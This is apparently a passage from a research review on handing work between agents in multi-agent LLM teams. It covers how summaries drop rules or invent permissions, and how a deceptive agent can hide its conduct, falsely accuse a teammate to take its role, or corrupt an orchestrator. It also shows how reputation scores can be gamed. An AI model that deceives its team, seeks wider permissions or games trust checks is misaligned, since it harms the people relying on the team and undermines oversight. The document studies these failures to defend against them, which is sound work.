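The table shows two of the successors. A step is one action or one tool result. The steps, tokens and prompt lengths are medians.

| Handover | Opening prompt (characters) | Qwen: solved | Qwen: steps | Qwen: tokens | Devstral: solved | Devstral: steps | Devstral: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
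| Files only | 7,200 | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| Full log | 87,000 | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Summary | 9,800 | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Structured record | 10,000 | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

When a successor received only the files, its opening prompt was short, but it used at least twice as many tokens overall as with the full log because it had to work out what its predecessor did. Token use was highest after a failed test, since files don't show what an agent tested or why it made its last change.

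The effect on the share of tasks solved was less consistent. The full log raised it by 6 to 15 percentage points, a statistically significant gain for all three successors. Summaries and structured records produced significant gains only for Devstral. The structured record did about as well as prose, and a program can check it for empty fields.

The solved rates also include 61 points where the code was already correct, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where work remained, successors given only the files solved 14% to 24% of tasks, and those given the best kind of handover solved 24% to 28%. A good handover saves a lot of work, but even with the best kind, successors failed most of the unfinished tasks.

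These predecessors were working normally when the researchers stopped them. A failed coder's history may be much less useful, and *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its researchers switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through tasks from the same benchmark. The successor always kept the edited files but got the full history, a summary of it or neither. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

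| Handover | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Strong model starts again | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | – | – |

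The cost in the last row includes the abandoned work, and the accuracy is that of the strong model working alone. For the Claude models, throwing away the weak model's work was cheaper and more accurate than continuing from its full history. The weak Claude model took about 80 steps per task, and continuing was probably so expensive because the strong model had to process that long history at a higher price. For the GPT models, starting again was more accurate but cost about 40% more.

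A strong model's history helps a weak successor, while a weak model's history seems to hold a strong successor back. This may explain why the full log helped in KC and Budathoki's main experiment, where the models were of similar size and successors were instructed to verify what they inherited. If agent 2 crashed after doing good work, its log is probably worth passing on. If it had a gray failure, agent 5 may do better with only the files, or with a clean copy from before the failure. This is an inference from weak models, which differ from a strong model with a corrupted context.

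A successor can also start with a short record and look up details when it needs them. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a design for moving work between coding agents, the new agent first reads short files covering the current state, decisions and tasks. It then requests only selected parts of the full log.

### Summaries of summaries

When a role changes hands several times, each new holder may write its notes from the previous holder's notes. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what gets lost this way using 56 small text games, each with hidden rules simple enough to explain in 300 characters. One agent played eight rounds of a game and kept its whole history. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent inherited only a 300-character note.

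All six models learned less in the chain. Depending on the model, 19% to 48% of the history's benefit was lost in the notes. After eight rounds, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after four.

Liu then varied the chain to find the cause. When each new agent got the complete record, it did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When each agent still got only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the record of every earlier round, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games where the loss was largest. The improvement was clearest for stronger models. With gpt-6.1-sol, these notes contained 47% of a game's rules, compared with 24% for notes based on earlier notes. Asking writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points, made little difference.

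For example, agent 2 might see a total that is a hundred times too large and blame the sample file in its notes. Agent 5 then sees the same error with another file and blames that file too. Someone who reads both logs can see that the cause is a mix-up over cents, but someone with only agent 5's note probably can't. If the role later moves to agent 6, the orchestrator should prepare the handover from the full log.

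### What current tools pass on

Kiro, Codex and Claude Code all let users switch models during a task. Ganz and colleagues describe passing the full history to the new model as the default. When a history grows too long, coding agents often replace most of it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Claude Code and Codex do this automatically, according to company documentation cited in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026). After compaction, the agent depends on the summary much as a successor depends on a handover.

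Some frameworks keep system messages, which hold the operator's standing instructions, when they compact the context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites documentation from LangChain and Microsoft that describes this. Rules that arrive in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output aren't protected in this way.

These defaults suit a healthy agent that continues its own work or changes models. After a gray failure, handing over the full history also hands over the corrupted context, and none of these methods revokes the old agent's access to tools.

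### Rules that weaken and permissions that widen

A rule can still be written down after a handover but no longer have any effect. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, which they call memory drift, a summary turns an instruction not to delete anything outside the authentication folder into "clean up irrelevant files". In another, which they call authority drift, an agent with permission only to inspect files delegates the work, and the next agent treats the delegation as permission to edit production settings.

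They argue that prohibitions can become vague and permissions can widen, but they don't measure how often either happens. Their experiment instead replays 4,979 records of multi-agent work to test whether checks on internal messages and shared memory can catch private information that reaches the wrong place. Filtering only the final answer left internal leaks in 68.8% of the records, the same as with no filter, while checking every transfer cut this to 4.6%. The result supports checking messages between agents.

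Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured the weakening of prohibitions. In their office tasks, a reviewer first recognized that an action needed an approval that was missing. A model then wrote a handover, and another agent chose an action without seeing the original policy. The researchers varied the kind of handover:

| Handover | Rule weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
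|---|---|---|
| Rule passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, with a fixed structure kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Compressed over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Rule fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The experiment shows that recognizing a rule correctly at one stage doesn't guarantee that the next stage will follow it. Its rates don't measure how often rules fail in ordinary work, because the researchers chose kinds of handover that put pressure on the rule, and the acting agent's default policy was to obey an explicit stop but proceed if there was only a caveat.

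Sun and colleagues also tried repairing damaged handovers by restoring four fields: a label marking that the action must stop, which approval is missing, who can give it, and what to do meanwhile. This cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Omitting the stop label raised the rate to 7.0%, but omitting any one of the other three fields left it at zero. A prompt to check authorization cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it left the handover unrepaired for whoever reads it next.

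Ordinary compaction can also drop a rule. Chen gave agents rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders, let the conversation grow, and then asked for something that broke the rule. Across seven models, agents never broke a rule they could still see. After compaction they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when nobody had stated it. In a closer check of 81 compacted conversations, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 that kept it and in 40% of the 63 that lost it.

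The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that read it. GLM broke rules 7% of the time after its own summaries but 53% of the time after DeepSeek's. Chen used very short summaries, which made losses more likely. Cutting the word limit from 300 to 15 lowered the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. Violations rose by 50 points for rules specific to an organization, but by only 6 points for general safety norms. If a summary omits a rule against deleting audit logs, the model may still hesitate to delete them, but it could not learn from training that these particular amounts are in cents.

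Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a protected system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule came from a user's instruction. Putting the rule back after every compaction eliminated violations and used about 47 extra tokens.

Summaries can also add permissions. In Chu's tests, an external record stated what each agent could do. Two AI readers confirmed false permissions in 0.1% of one small model's summaries and 1.3% of another's, and false restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher because the readers checked only summaries that a program had flagged. Some summaries presented approval to delete one record as approval to delete others, which is similar to what Li and colleagues call authority drift. Another summary presented a colleague's approval of a change as valid after the colleague had withdrawn it.

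False permissions are rare here, but they seem to make unauthorized actions more likely when they occur. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text and reran the successor, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs in one analysis and from 17 to 11 of 48 in a later set. Chu decided on the first analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The planned test of invented restrictions found no clear effect. Successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with neutral text.

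When Chu replaced the vague line "Some actions need approval." with one that explained where requirements come from, agents invented restrictions less often, and the rate on new tasks fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still requested the approvals they did need about as often as before.

For the expense team, the obvious precaution is to keep rules and permissions out of the summary. The orchestrator can copy them word for word from its own records and set agent 5's access through the tools. A false claim in the summary that agent 5 has write access then does little harm, because the file tool will refuse the edit. Li and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which each rule has a scope, a version number and an expiry time. Software checks these before any critical action and blocks an agent working from an old version. This guarantee holds only if every critical action goes through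 the check and the software correctly predicts what the action will do, which can be hard for a shell command.

### When the old coder is still running

When a coder is merely slow, a timeout can lead the orchestrator to replace it while it is still working:

| Time | Agent 2 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the file and asks its model to finish the function | |
| 10:01:00 | Still waiting for the model | Gets the role when the timeout expires |
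| 10:01:10 | | Reads the file |
| 10:01:40 | | Saves a correct function |
| 10:01:50 | Gets an answer and saves it over agent 5's version | |
| 10:02:00 | | Reports that the function is finished |

The tester then runs agent 2's code, mistaking it for agent 5's. If the test fails, the orchestrator may attribute the failure to agent 5 and replace that agent too. Distributed computing has several standard methods for preventing this kind of conflict.

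**A lease** gives an agent a role for a limited time. Agent 2 might hold the coder's role until 10:01:00 and have to renew the lease to continue. The orchestrator waits until the lease runs out before appointing agent 5, so it doesn't need a reply from agent 2. A lease alone can't stop agent 2 from changing the file after 10:01:00. Its clock could be slow, or it could check the lease at 10:00:59 and start a save that reaches the file a minute later.

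**A numbered ownership token**, often called a fencing token, stops the late save. Each time the role changes hands, the orchestrator issues a higher number, so agent 2 holds number 1 and agent 5 holds number 2. Every save includes the agent's number, and the file store rejects any save whose number is lower than the highest it has received. By 10:01:50 the store has received number 2, so it rejects agent 2's version, which has number 1.

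The orchestrator should register the new number with the store before agent 5 starts reading. Otherwise, if agent 2 had saved at 10:01:20, after agent 5 read the file but before agent 5 saved anything, the store would have accepted the old number. Agent 5 would then have overwritten agent 2's work without having read it. The store's check of the number would also stop an outdated save from an agent that leaves and later returns, as agents do in some of DRAMA's tests.

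The file store has to enforce the numbers because agent 2 won't receive an instruction to stop while it waits for its model. This protection fails if agents can bypass the store by changing files through a terminal. In that case, each holder of the role can work on a separate copy, and the orchestrator accepts changes only from the current holder's copy. The orchestrator can still keep agent 2's late version for review, since the function may be good.

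**Repeatable operations** let agent 5 redo actions that agent 2 may have completed before losing the role. Suppose agent 2 logged that it started to update the March total but didn't log a result. Agent 5 can safely repeat the action if it was "set March to 425.00", but repeating "add 425.00 to March" could count the amount twice. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

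Some services make other actions safe to repeat by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. With language models, the key should identify the task, such as "March report to client". A key calculated from the message text wouldn't work, because agent 5 would probably word its message differently.

None of these methods can undo an action that has already affected the outside world. If agent 2 emailed the client a wrong total at 10:00:30, a key can stop agent 5 from sending a duplicate, but it can't recall the first email. A correction would need its own key, or the service might reject it as a repeat. A refund can compensate for a payment through a second transaction, but a published password stays exposed. The orchestrator can reduce the risk by holding irreversible actions in a queue and releasing them only if they carry the current ownership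 number. If it isn't clear whether an email went out, agent 5 should check the sent folder or ask a person before trying again.

### Adaptive Role Reassignment

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A server lists the tools it offers and the inputs each one needs. An application sends a request in the standard format and gets a result back, so agents can share a file tool or database without custom code for each connection. *Advancing Multi-Agent Systems Through Model Context Protocol* (Krishnan, 2025) proposes also using MCP to standardize how agents share context. In a handover, MCP makes it easier to connect agent 5 to agent 2's tools, but agent 5 doesn't learn from the connection what agent 2 was doing with them.

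The preprint *Adaptive Multi-Agent Role Reassignment over Model Context Protocol for Resilient AI Orchestration* adds two elements to MCP for handing over work between agents. RoleState is a saved snapshot of an agent's conversation, tool use and pending actions. RoleSwap is a message that securely transfers the snapshot to a new agent. A policy based on measures of performance and confidence determines when the swap happens.

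This covers several of the things a successor needs, and the list of pending actions is particularly useful because a prose summary can easily omit them. The abstract doesn't list permissions among the snapshot's contents. A crashed coder can't save a snapshot, so the system must have saved it earlier, and an action listed as pending may have finished since then. After a gray failure, an accurate snapshot could give the new agent the same corrupted context that made the old one fail.

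According to the abstract, Adaptive Role Reassignment raises task completion by up to 28% and cuts the delay in recovering from a failure by more than 35%, with negligible overhead. The evaluation included artificial stress tests, data analysis and news summarization. The abstract omits the number of runs and which systems were used as "fixed-role baselines". Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, lists none for this one.

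"Up to 28%" is a best case, and it could mean a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. From a completion rate of 50%, the first would give 64% and the second 78%. The choice of baseline matters even more, because the fixed-role systems, like the baselines in DRAMA's robustness test, may have had no way to replace a failed agent. Testing whether RoleState itself helps would require comparing the same swaps run with the snapshot, with a short summary and with only the files.

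## Deceptive agents and attacks on the assignment of roles

A crashed coder sends nothing, and a coder with a gray failure sends bad work without trying to hide it. A deceptive agent, however, can choose what the rest of the team sees. It may write good code until a critical moment, blame another agent for damage it caused itself, or argue for a role with more permissions. An orchestrator decides who keeps a role largely from evidence that the agents supply, so a deceptive agent can use failover to harm the team.

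Suppose the tester in the expense team is adversarial and falsely reports that the coder's functions fail. If the orchestrator acts on these reports, it removes a healthy coder. If the tester is also the coder's first backup, the tester then gains write access to the project's files. The failover works as designed but leaves the team worse off than fixed roles would have.

In *TAMAS*, a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) call an agent "Byzantine" if it sends contradictory or nonsensical output. They note that such an agent is easier to detect than a persuasive one. The term is broader in distributed computing, where a Byzantine component may do anything, including behaving perfectly for a while or sending different messages to different peers.

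### How many traitors a team can tolerate

The term comes from a 1982 paper in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals who have to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. All the honest generals must settle on the same order, and if the one who sent it is honest, they must settle on the order that was sent. If messages carry no signatures, n participants can guarantee this despite f traitors only if

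n ≥ 3f + 1.

Five agents can therefore tolerate one traitor. Two traitors would require a team of seven.

A team of three shows why the limit exists. Suppose the planner tells the coder that amounts are in cents, and the tester tells the coder that the planner said dollars. The coder can't tell whether the tester is lying or the planner told them different things, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If the coder's rule is to believe the planner, the tester will follow the same rule, and a lying planner can make the coder use cents and the tester use dollars. Under any other rule, a lying tester can make the coder reject an honest planner's instruction.

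Adding the reviewer solves the problem. The planner sends its instruction to the other three, each of them relays it to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three versions. If the tester lies, the coder still has "cents" from the planner and the reviewer. If the planner lies, the other three relay honestly, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same conclusion. This takes nine messages instead of three. With seven agents and two traitors, the same procedure takes 156.

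The 3f + 1 bound applies only partly to language-model teams. If agents sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the coder can ask the tester for the planner's signed instruction. The bound then no longer applies, provided messages arrive within a known time. A log that every agent can read and none can edit has much the same effect, because the planner can't tell the coder one thing and the tester another. A team of five can then outvote two traitors among its members, but it depends on whoever runs the log.

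The proof also assumes that honest participants make no mistakes. An honest coder may misread an instruction, share the tester's blind spots or abandon a correct answer after a peer's wrong feedback, as some of AgentVerse's agents did. A team that satisfies the bound can therefore still agree unanimously on something false. But one honest agent can sometimes find the right answer alone, by solving the problem or running the code. The bound matters most for facts that are settled only by agreement, such as which agent is now the coder. If honest agents disagree about that, two of them may edit the same file.

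### How RAPS lowers a suspect's influence

Adaptive influence, like Darabi and colleagues' trust score, gives more weight or more work to agents with good records. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system that does this without an orchestrator. An agent publishes a message without naming a recipient, and software compares the message with the other agents' role descriptions to find suitable recipients. Agents can also rewrite their own role descriptions as the work develops. Because these descriptions affect what work an agent gets, the system has to use the agent's reputation to limit what it can gain by exaggerating.

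The agent that passed on the work judges the result, scoring s = 0 for useful work and s = 1 for misbehavior such as a factual error or misuse of a tool. It keeps two totals for each peer, both starting at 1, and updates them after each judgment:

x ← 0.9x + s,  y ← 0.9y + (1 − s).

The ratio x/(x + y) measures suspicion, although the paper calls it reputation. An agent gives no more work to a peer it scores at 0.7 or above.

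A newcomer's ratio starts at 0.50. One bad result raises it to 0.68 and a second to 0.77, so two early mistakes cut the newcomer off. An agent with a long clean record can deliver 12 bad results in a row before it reaches the limit. The decay factor of 0.9 makes RAPS react faster to betrayal than a trust formula without decay, but still too slowly to stop a single harmful act.

RAPS also lets agents ask each other for their records, which speeds up detection but creates an opening for false accusations. An agent compares the witness's record of a peer with its own opinion and computes

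|m_w − m_o| / √(v_w + v_o),

where m_w and m_o are the averages of the two distributions and v_w and v_o are their variances. If the result reaches a threshold δ, the report counts as incompatible, which also lowers the agent's trust in the witness. Otherwise, the agent adds a fraction of the witness's totals to its own.

Suppose δ is 2 and the fraction is 0.2, and a dishonest tester tells the planner that the coder's totals are x = 9 and y = 1. If the planner has its own long record of the coder's good work, with x = 1 and y = 9, the result is 6.3 and the planner rejects the accusation. If the coder is new, the planner has no evidence of its own, so the result is 1.3 and it accepts the report. This single report raises its suspicion of the coder from 0.50 to the 0.70 limit.

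A replacement is therefore easier to discredit than the agent it replaced, which is a problem for failover. The test can also reject a true warning. If a coder with a long clean record turns against the team and the tester notices first, the planner dismisses the tester's report as it would a false one.

Anyone implementing RAPS should also check the condition for accepting witnesses. In the paper, RAPS accepts a witness whose trust rating is above a threshold, but the update rule raises that rating with each incompatible report. As written, the condition therefore favors the least reliable witnesses, presumably because of a slip in the notation.

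### When most of the team is lying

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. They replaced the normal role of some agents with that of a liar who gives misleading reasoning. The table gives accuracy for teams of five:

| Liars | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Debate | Puppeteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
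| 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 32.0% |

With one liar on the team, RAPS answered one fewer question correctly, a difference that could be chance. With three liars, RAPS answered 127 questions correctly and the version without reputation answered 51, a gap far too large to be chance. In a team of ten with five liars, RAPS scored 86.3%, compared with 53.6% without reputation.

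This doesn't contradict the Byzantine bound, because an exam question has a right answer that one agent can find alone. A majority of liars could win any vote about who is reliable, but in RAPS no agent has to accept the majority's opinion. Each agent starts from its own judgment of the work it receives and discounts reports that conflict with that judgment, so reputation depends on the honest agents' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

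The underlying model answered 81.7% of the questions correctly on its own and 83.0% with step-by-step reasoning. RAPS also scored 83.0% with three liars on the team, so the reputation system preserved roughly what one honest agent could have achieved by ignoring its colleagues. That is much better than being misled by them, but it leaves no advantage from working as a team.

The anchor would be weaker for work that agents can't check from their own knowledge. If the coder and tester have both lost the note about cents, they may judge an honest planner's corrections to be errors. Only an outside check, such as a file with a known total, could show who is right.

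The liars were also fairly easy to defend against. They were told to lie, so they had no reason to build up a good record first. In the paper's example, a question about a car journey, a lying programmer gives stationary traffic a speed of 5. The agent that passed on the work notices the error, and the team uses another agent's answer. The paper reports no separate test of agents that do good work but falsely accuse others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RAPS is vulnerable at the start, before agents have collected enough evidence, and suggest carrying reputations over from earlier sessions.

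RAPS did much worse in MeshHeal's tests with two degraded agents. Those agents weren't lying, and the tasks were different, but the result suggests that RAPS's accuracy on MMLU may not carry over to every kind of fault.

### Learning whom to listen to

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead changes influence by having agents learn when to communicate. In each round, an agent takes one of six actions: work alone, send its message to everyone, query one peer, collect messages from everyone, pass its work to the next agent for checking, or debate with one partner. These choices determine who hears from whom. A final agent then combines the outputs into an answer.

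A small neural network estimates the value of each action for each agent, and a second network combines the values of the chosen actions into a value for the team. The team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises, so each agent can pick the action with its highest estimated value, and the combination will have the highest estimated value for the team. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes token use.

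To test robustness, the researchers replaced one of three agents with an adversary that deliberately gave wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Agent Q-Mix's accuracy fell by 2.86 points, from 92.86% to 90.00%. LLM-Debate lost 8.57 points, and GPTSwarm and AutoGen lost 10.00 points each.

The test had only 70 questions. Agent Q-Mix lost two correct answers, LLM-Debate lost six, and the other two systems lost seven each. A difference of four or five answers could well be chance, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish that Agent Q-Mix is more robust than the other systems.

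Jiang and colleagues suggest that the learned policy limits the adversary's influence by giving it fewer connections. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't show it. A direct test would compare how many agents heard from the adversary with how many heard from the honest agent it replaced. The policy was trained on 15 examples per subject area, and the published training procedure includes no adversaries that the policy could have learned to recognize.

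The method also relies on every agent following the learned policy. An adversary that chose its own action could send its wrong answer to everyone in every round. To prevent this, software outside the agents would have to enforce the policy's communication choices. The final agent also needs protection, because it can ignore everything the others agreed on.

### Choosing an agent by its label

An attacker who can't corrupt a trusted agent may still be able to make a bad one look trustworthy. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested how orchestrators respond to agents' labels. Each orchestrator had four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. In some tasks, the labels misstated a subagent's model, its tier (frontier or cheaper) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs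 from eight orchestrators in three software environments.

In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool had a script that deleted every cache folder. The orchestrator let a subagent falsely labeled as a member of the orchestrator's own family run the tool, while the true family member only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

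Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the team's final action, which the risky response governed in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Some of the difference may not come from the labels, because the set of models behind them also changes in the paper's side-by-side examples.

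Mao and colleagues report that orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and software. This figure covers a small part of the data, since the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 runs. More often, orchestrators received no contradiction. When they could choose which subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks had no evidence against any response. Requiring them to consult all four reduced this to 48.8%.

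When all four subagents were consulted and contradicting evidence was available, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a harmful action was completed, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

Some subagents had instructions to seek authority, the closest case to an agent trying to get a better role. They did slightly less damage than the others, so an agent that the orchestrator already trusts can be dangerous without asking for more power. In tasks where at least one subagent gave an unsafe response, the risk spread in 23.9% of those with an authority-seeking subagent, 26.2% of those with one that ignored risk, and 29.2% of those with one that followed the attack.

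The researchers then tried three defenses with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures across the three environments. Requiring a check before any action helped in two environments, but in the third the orchestrator often received too few responses to check against. The check also increased the time per task in one environment from 153 to 341 seconds. Proving that labels were genuine increased the harm in the final state in all three environments, from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale in the worst case. A genuine label correctly identifies the model, but that model may have read a poisoned file.

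None of the three defenses reduced final harm in every environment. Hiding labels, the most consistent defense on other measures, slightly increased final harm in two environments. A language model did most of the scoring, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96 runs.

In mixed-model teams, orchestrators gave a subagent from their own model family about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even split would. This preference makes a common-cause failure more likely. It also affects corrections, and orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from their own family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another. For failover, these results support choosing a successor by its record of checked work, with its model name hidden from the orchestrator.

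### When the orchestrator is the target

Corrupting an orchestrator affects every assignment it makes, whereas deceiving it affects only the decisions that depend on the deception. Li and colleagues tested this on Puppeteer, whose central controller selects each agent in turn. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 77.8% when one ordinary agent was a liar, and to 13.7% (21 of 153 questions) when the controller was. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the controller had steered the team toward wrong answers rather than just stopping it from working.

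The test shows how much depends on the controller, but other central controllers may be harder to corrupt. An orchestrator written in ordinary code, for example, has no role instructions for an attacker to rewrite, though false reports can still mislead it.

There is little other evidence, and MA-Mesh's attack tests left out its meta-agent. In a May 2026 survey, Zhang found that most published attacks target messages or tools, while attacks on orchestrators and roles are "barely studied". Zhang gives one example, in which a poisoned summary leads an orchestrator to start the wrong subagent or send it the wrong task. Zhang found no published way to train orchestrators against this. The survey covers 84 works that Zhang selected, not the whole field, and the study of agent labels appeared four months after it.

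### One orchestrator or many judges

Distributing the decision removes the single point of failure, but the evidence doesn't show that distributed teams are safer overall. Kavathekar and colleagues compared three arrangements. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator assigns the work. In Round Robin, agents take turns in a fixed order, and in Swarm, each agent chooses the next. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over ten models:

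| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim that the request comes from an authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Instruction planted in outside content | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent sending bad output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents contradicting each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents colluding | 4% | 13% | 3% |

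Magentic-One had the lowest rate for four of the six attacks. Its clearest advantage was against planted instructions, but its agents refused in only about 4% of those runs. Another 69% counted as failed attempts, so much of the apparent safety came from agents failing to finish. The models tested are also old by now, with GPT-4o among the strongest.

Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure, but none of their six attacks specifically targets it, so the table leaves out the main weakness of central assignment. Together, the table and the Puppeteer result suggest that an orchestrator can help contain a bad worker as long as the orchestrator itself is sound.

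Distributed teams, which have no orchestrator, need more time and more messages to reassign a role. A suspect coder keeps its write access while the other agents discuss what to do, and if their messages arrive at different times, two agents may each conclude that they are its successor. An orchestrator can revoke the coder's access and name one successor in a single step.

False accusations are the other cost. Suppose a team removes any agent that at least k others accuse. If f agents are adversarial, k has to be at least f + 1, or they can remove whomever they like. The honest agents must also be numerous enough to reach k without help:

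| Adversaries among five agents | Accusers needed | Honest agents available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

With two adversaries, removing either one requires every honest agent to notice the problem. With three, no removal threshold works, because a low one lets the adversaries remove honest agents and a high one lets them block their own removal. These numbers overstate the team's protection, because honest agents also accuse each other by mistake, and their mistakes tend to coincide.

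A central orchestrator has the same problem, since it also has to decide whose complaints to believe. It can reduce the damage by requiring less evidence for urgent, temporary steps than for permanent ones. One credible report might be enough to suspend the coder's network access, which delays the team briefly if the report is false. Giving the role to another agent should require evidence that the orchestrator can check, such as a failing test it can rerun. The orchestrator can also bar an accuser from taking over the role of the agent it accused, so the tester can't gain write access by calling the coder's functions broken.

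## Blurred roles, lost independent checks and repeated reassignment

Role drift occurs when an agent takes on another role's work without being reassigned. Suppose the tester in the expense team finds a wrong total and rewrites the function instead of reporting the error. The new code may well be correct, but the orchestrator's records still list the coder as its author, and the only agent that has tested the function is the one that wrote it.

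### Drift during a task

Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, treat role drift as a breach of contract. Each role lists what its holder must and must not do, and a message can break these rules even if everything in it is true. In one example, an executor, whose job is to carry out actions that others have approved, says it will mark a request as approved itself.

Their system, Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), checks each message before the other agents see it:

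1. An encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, represents what the message does.
2. ATC measures how far the message lies from the sender's role (D_out) and how much it overlaps with other roles (D_leak). It also measures how much of the message consists of kinds of statement the role isn't allowed to make (D_ling), and counts the contract rules it breaks (D_logic).
3. It combines these into a drift score, E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5·D_ling + 0.75·D_logic.
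4. A language model rewrites the message to fit the sender's role. ATC scores the new version and releases it.

In the published algorithm, the second score doesn't block anything, so a rewrite that still breaks the contract goes through.

To test the drift score, the researchers used a fixed rubric to label turns from two benchmarks, EntCollabBench (office work with permissions and approvals) and MultiAgentBench (general teamwork). The score averaged 0.36 for turns that stayed in role and 1.47 for turns that had drifted. The paper doesn't give the number of labeled turns or the share that had drifted.

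The main experiments give a better idea of how often drift occurs, because an automated judge decided whether each turn fitted the agent's role. When only the prompts defined the roles, the judge found 27% of turns on EntCollabBench out of role in a team of ten agents running on the same model. In a team of twelve agents from at least five model families, it found 33%. The table shows what happened in the larger team under different kinds of control:

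| Control | Turns in role (EntCollabBench) | Tasks completed (EntCollabBench) | Issues resolved (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% | 30.7% |
| Role stated on every message | 72.6% | 62.9% | 32.6% |
| Fixed workflow | 78.2% | 66.8% | 36.4% |
| ATC | 93.5% | 76.4% | 44.2% |

Maliha and colleagues attribute the higher task success to reduced drift. However, ATC also rewrites every message, and the paper has no control condition that rewrites messages without guidance about roles, so some of the gain may come from the extra draft. The reported number of model calls is also puzzling. Rewriting every message should roughly double it, but the paper reports 15.2 calls per task with ATC and 12.4 with prompts only.

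The judge's verdicts may also be unreliable. The judge rated only 65.8% of a single agent's turns as in role, even though that agent did all the work and had no colleagues whose roles it could drift into. The paper reports no check of the judge against human ratings.

One of the stress tests comes close to role reassignment. It changed an earlier decision partway through the task, then tested whether agents respected the updated division of labor. The success rate was 44.1% with prompts only, 58.6% with a fixed workflow and 72.1% with ATC. Compared with the ordinary tasks, success fell by 15 points with prompts only and 4 points with ATC.

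ATC computes its description of each role before the task starts. If the orchestrator then moved the coder's role to the tester, it would also have to give the tester the coder's contract, or ATC would treat the tester's code as drift and rewrite it. Even with the right contracts, strict enforcement can damage useful work, because roles legitimately overlap. In an audit of 100 turns with such overlap, Maliha and colleagues report harmful rewrites in 5.6% of cases at the normal setting and 18.4% at a stricter one. These percentages can't be simple counts out of 100, and they don't explain how they calculated them.

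### Drift that training rewards

Drift can also make a team more accurate. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, studied agents that drift during training, as reinforcement learning changes their models. They trained two small teams with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

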